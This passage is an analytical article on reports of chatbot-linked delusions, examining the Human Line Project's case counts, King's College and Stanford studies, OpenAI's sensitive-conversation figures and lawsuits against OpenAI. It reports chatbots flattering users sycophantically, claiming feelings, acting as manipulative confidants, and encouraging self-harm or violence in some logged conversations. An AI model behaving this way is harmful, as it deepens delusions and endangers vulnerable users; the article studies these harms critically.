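Peers are also available when clinicians are not. In August 2025 a retired woman flew to the home of her son, who was addicted to methamphetamine and deeply involved with ChatGPT. On some nights she sat at the top of the stairs while he screamed and threw things in the basement, and Dex kept her company by text. She also texted suicide hotlines. This division of labour seems reasonable, provided the family knows which to contact in an emergency.

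Nobody appears to have measured whether the group works. The Stanford study by Moore and colleagues drew on the project's contacts, but it analysed chat logs and did not follow members of the group. To test the moderators' claims, researchers would need to know how many members return to their chatbots or end up in hospital, and how similar people fare without the group. Brooks's description of relapses is the closest thing to outcome data, but he does not say how many people relapsed or how many never came back.

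## What do the collected cases show, and how have they been used?

In January 2026, Brisson told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that the project had "300 cases of psychosis, with 82 hospitalizations and a dozen deaths". Clinicians who later read most of the project's forms found support for a weaker claim, that a few hundred people had blamed chatbots for harm, often serious, and that a little over half of the usable accounts clearly described delusions.

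### What counts as a case

The total grew at a fairly even pace of about 30 cases a month, both before and after late November 2025. Brisson's first week on Reddit brought about ten replies. Patriquin reported more than 240 cases by 27 November, and Brisson put the total at 300 two months later.

A case is essentially one completed questionnaire. The version for friends and relatives has 13 fields, including a tick-box list under the question "What is the type of harm caused?" The options include hospitalisation, arrest, psychosis, delusions, anxiety, deaths, and the loss of a job, a home or custody of a child. One tick is enough to report a hospitalisation, and the question is worded as though the chatbot caused whatever the respondent ticks. Some respondents may tick only "anxiety", so the number of forms can't be treated as the number of psychosis cases.

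*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at King's College London, gives the fullest account of what people wrote. The team describes the reports as unverified and could not confirm diagnoses. Brisson is a co-author and supplied the data, but the King's researchers coded the reports without him, and the project removed names and contact details before sharing the forms.

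### What clinicians found in the forms

The team received 237 responses between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. They discarded blank forms, duplicates and responses with too little detail, which left 95 accounts from affected people and 90 from others, mostly parents, siblings, children and partners. Two raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third settled disagreements.

| Reported feature | Accounts (of 185) | Share |
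|---|---|---|
| Delusions clearly present | 102 | 55% |
| Social isolation | 105 | 57% |
| Relationship breakdown | 61 | 33% |
| Hospital admission | 39 | 21% |
| Job loss | 31 | 17% |
| Involuntary admission | 16 | 9% |

More than a fifth of the forms were unusable. If the same was true of Brisson's 300, about 235 would be usable, and about 130 of those would clearly describe delusions. But he may have removed the unusable forms before counting. The raters' figure is also uncertain, because they initially agreed about delusions in only 71 per cent of accounts and left out accounts that only possibly mentioned delusions.

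The death counts are harder to reconcile. Brisson said "a dozen" in his opening statement and "dozens" a few moments later, though he was speaking French and the quotes come from the published English translation. Morrin and colleagues found four suicides, all reported by other people. The rest of Brisson's dozen may date from before August 2025, or may not have been suicides, since the team had no category for other deaths.

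Hospitalisations made up 82 of Brisson's 300 cases, or 27 per cent. This figure does not measure the risk to chatbot users, or even to users who become deluded, because the selection that probably filled Brisson's first ten replies with severe cases affects the whole collection. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people had delusional episodes and 50 of them went to hospital. If 40 per cent of the hospital cases reached the project but only 6 per cent of the others did, it would receive 20 hospital cases and 57 others. Hospitalisations would then make up 26 per cent of its files, when the true rate was 5 per cent. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so the project's figure cannot be corrected for this bias.

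The forms are also relevant to Brisson's statement to MPs that "this can happen to anyone". An earlier psychiatric diagnosis was mentioned in 32 per cent of all accounts, but that figure is misleadingly low because the relatives' form had no question about it. Among people describing their own experience, 55 per cent reported an earlier diagnosis, and 8 per cent had previously been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Many people still reported no psychiatric history, as Brisson did for his relative. The 55 per cent figure suggests that prior illness matters, unless people with a diagnosis were more willing to fill in a form.

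Affected people and their relatives often described different things. Isolation appeared in 84 per cent of the relatives' accounts and 31 per cent of the first-hand ones, and belief in a conscious AI appeared in 46 per cent and 17 per cent respectively. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in a delusion may not recognise it, or that relatives report more severe cases. The second explanation fits poorly with the rates of hospital admission, which were nearly equal in the two groups, at 22 and 20 per cent. The relatives' form also contains direct questions about isolation and AI consciousness, which must have raised the relatives' figures for both.

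Brisson's relative fell under the influence of AlisS within days of ordinary use. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months among the forms that included it. Although this figure doesn't measure how long people took to become deluded, it makes the founding case look unusually fast.

In most of the 86 accounts with a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI's sycophantic update and ChatGPT's extended memory both arrived in April, but also that chatbot use was growing. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days, so it can hardly explain harm that began in August. The survey's timing may explain part of the cluster, because the survey opened in August and people tend to report recent experiences.

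### OpenAI's weekly figures

Brisson also gave the committee two much larger numbers, which he attributed to OpenAI. He said that 540,000 people a week discuss psychotic ideas with ChatGPT and 2.5 million discuss suicidal ideation. These numbers must come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post of 27 October that contains percentages but no head counts. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

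OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, as Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics noted. The technology site The Decoder applied these percentages to that figure and got 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for suicidal tendencies. Brisson's first number is therefore about right, although OpenAI wrote of "possible signs" and he spoke of people discussing psychotic ideas. His second, 2.5 million, is about double The Decoder's figure. He may have added the separate 0.15 per cent of users who showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would give 2.4 million. But emotional attachment is different from suicidal ideation, and OpenAI warned that its categories overlap.

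The psychosis estimate is uncertain. OpenAI explained that a detector for something rare has to tolerate false positives to catch a useful share of the true cases. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false alarms a week, most of the 560,000 users in the estimate. Missed cases would instead make the estimate too low. OpenAI's post does not include either error rate.

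The project's cases are not a useful sample of the hundreds of thousands of users in OpenAI's data, though Patriquin called them "a small sample" of that group. OpenAI estimated how many people in one week send ChatGPT messages that look like signs of an emergency, whatever the cause. That estimate could include a man with long-standing schizophrenia who mentions his delusions while asking for a recipe. The project counts users of any chatbot, over many months, when somebody believes the chatbot did harm. Brisson's relative might have appeared in both counts, but dividing 300 by 560,000 gives neither the risk of harm nor the share of victims the project has found.

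### What the chat logs add

The Stanford-led study by Moore and colleagues used the conversations themselves, whereas a form can only contain what someone remembers or has noticed. The researchers recruited participants through an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026, advertised it publicly and on a private social media site, and took referrals from journalists. The Human Line Project supplied further logs with identifiers removed and the owners' consent.

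All 19 final participants showed signs of delusion because the team excluded logs without such signs. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how many people who complain of chatbot harm are deluded. The team also excluded eight logs that were not in English and others in unreadable formats. Two of the 19 participants account for nearly half of the 391,562 messages.

The researchers read samples of the messages and drew up 28 codes, such as the chatbot claiming feelings or the user expressing thoughts of suicide. There were too many messages to code by hand, so they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score each one from 0 to 10 for how well it matched a code, usually with seven as the threshold for a match. To test this, people coded 560 messages, half of them drawn at random. In the random half, the model flagged 49 matches. The human majority agreed with 19 of those and found six that the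 model had missed, so the model flagged about twice as many matches as people did. Some of the study's percentages are therefore probably too high, and Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or as a first filter.

Users' messages about suicide and violence received a more careful check, in which two researchers reviewed every one that the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

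The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged the user in response to the 82 messages about harming others. The figure is a third in the introduction and a chart, but 17 per cent in the main text. The lower figure may be a mistake, since the chatbots discouraged violence 16.7 per cent of the time.

OpenAI helped to fund the work with a gift and free use of its models, and Google also gave credits. Most of the messages that could be traced to a model came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the results are unflattering to OpenAI, so possible leniency towards it is a less serious concern than the small pool of people. Some participants had already appeared in prominent news stories, and a companion study interviewed many of the same people. Readers could easily mistake a newspaper story, a paper on chat logs and an interview study for three independent confirmations when they describe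 the same few episodes.

Another project, with Zeynep Tüfekçi of Princeton University, was "in the preliminary stages" in November 2025, according to Patriquin. Brisson named Princeton and Stanford to MPs as partners but said that "none has been researched so far", presumably meaning that no results had come out. The Stanford paper followed in March 2026 and the King's analysis in September. Tüfekçi did not co-write either.

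### The lawsuits

The project's work with Meetali Jain reached the courts before any of this research appeared. Her organisation and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025). Patriquin's article of 27 November wrongly dates them to "last month".

Some plaintiffs are relatives of people who died by suicide, and others say they survived delusions that ChatGPT induced. Fortune (2025) reported that the suits concerned six adults and one teenager, and that they accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The Tech Justice Law Project's press release (2025) lists claims that include wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and product liability.

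Allan Brooks, whom the project had referred to Jain, is one of the seven plaintiffs. He says that his three weeks with ChatGPT ruined his reputation, alienated him from his family and led to a mental health crisis. TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis* describes him as an entrepreneur for whom ChatGPT went from coding assistant to "manipulative confidant". This is hard to reconcile with his being a recruiter who began by asking about pi. The same article reports that another plaintiff spent 63 days in hospital, and that all seven say ChatGPT's memory let it tailor its replies to their weaknesses.

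Ten days before the filing, OpenAI reported in its post on sensitive conversations that the newest GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92 per cent of a set of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27 per cent for the version released in August. OpenAI can cite this as evidence that it acted, while the plaintiffs can ask why it had not acted earlier. But OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 27 per cent figure does not describe ordinary use.

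At a hearing in January 2026, one MP said OpenAI had claimed, in its defence to an earlier suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, that its moderation tool could detect self-harm content with up to 99.8 per cent accuracy. Steven Adler, who had helped to create the tool, answered that it was useful but had no effect "if you leave it on the shelf". Brisson spoke at the same hearing of "dozens of cases" being presented in the United States.

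Brisson told The Hustle that his first thought was of "the next mass tort", which matters to some extent for the evidence. A person who hopes to sue has a reason to blame the chatbot and play down earlier illness, and a project that hopes for lawsuits has little reason to discourage either. The tick-box list reads a little like a schedule of damages, although lost jobs and broken marriages are also what a worried family would notice. Brooks has simultaneously been a project employee and a plaintiff, and Moore and colleagues thank both him and Brisson for connecting them with participants.

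There is no clear sign, though, that lawsuits inflated the count. Cases arrived at about the same monthly rate before and after the suits made the news. A better test would check whether forms submitted after 6 November mention less psychiatric history or more financial loss than those submitted before. The King's data cover both periods, so this test is possible. The team also reports that no payment to any author or organisation depended on including a report or on the findings, and that its copy of the data may be used only for non-commercial research.

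A lawsuit also allows far closer scrutiny of an individual's story than a questionnaire does. OpenAI's lawyers have strong reason to demand a plaintiff's medical records and complete chat history, including the parts the plaintiff would rather leave out. The courts may therefore produce the best evidence yet about whether the chatbot caused the illness in the few people who sue, but they will reveal much less about the hundreds who only filled in the questionnaire.

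### What Brisson asked of Parliament

Bad roads between Trois-Rivières and Ottawa made Brisson miss the first hour of the hearing, and he shared the second with Adler and Miotti. He did not bring a draft law. When an MP asked whether Canada needed a separate AI act or changes to existing laws, he did not choose. He said that rebuilding from scratch and predicting the next three to five years were both extremely hard.

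His requests emerged from his answers. Besides studies before release and lawsuits, he asked for:

- **Disclosure:** companies should show where the limits of their systems are and admit what they do not yet understand.
- **Education:** users should learn that chatbots invent things and are trained to tell people what they want to hear.
- **Research money:** universities needed funding to study the project's cases.

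He said, when discussing education, that AI "will hallucinate 28.4% of the time", but gave no source. No single figure can be right, because the rate depends on the model and the question. The request is modest, but meeting it may not be enough, because warnings did not stop the spirals in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

The collected cases best support Brisson's request for research. Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection", a term from drug safety, where scattered reports of side effects can justify a proper study but can't show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. They want researchers to follow users over time. Moore and colleagues want AI companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and health authorities. Chatbots would then be treated more like medicines, as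 Brisson had in mind, and there would be less need to search Reddit for victims.

In his closing remarks, Brisson told the MPs that no one had read the conversations. "Just reading the conversations opens your eyes," he said.
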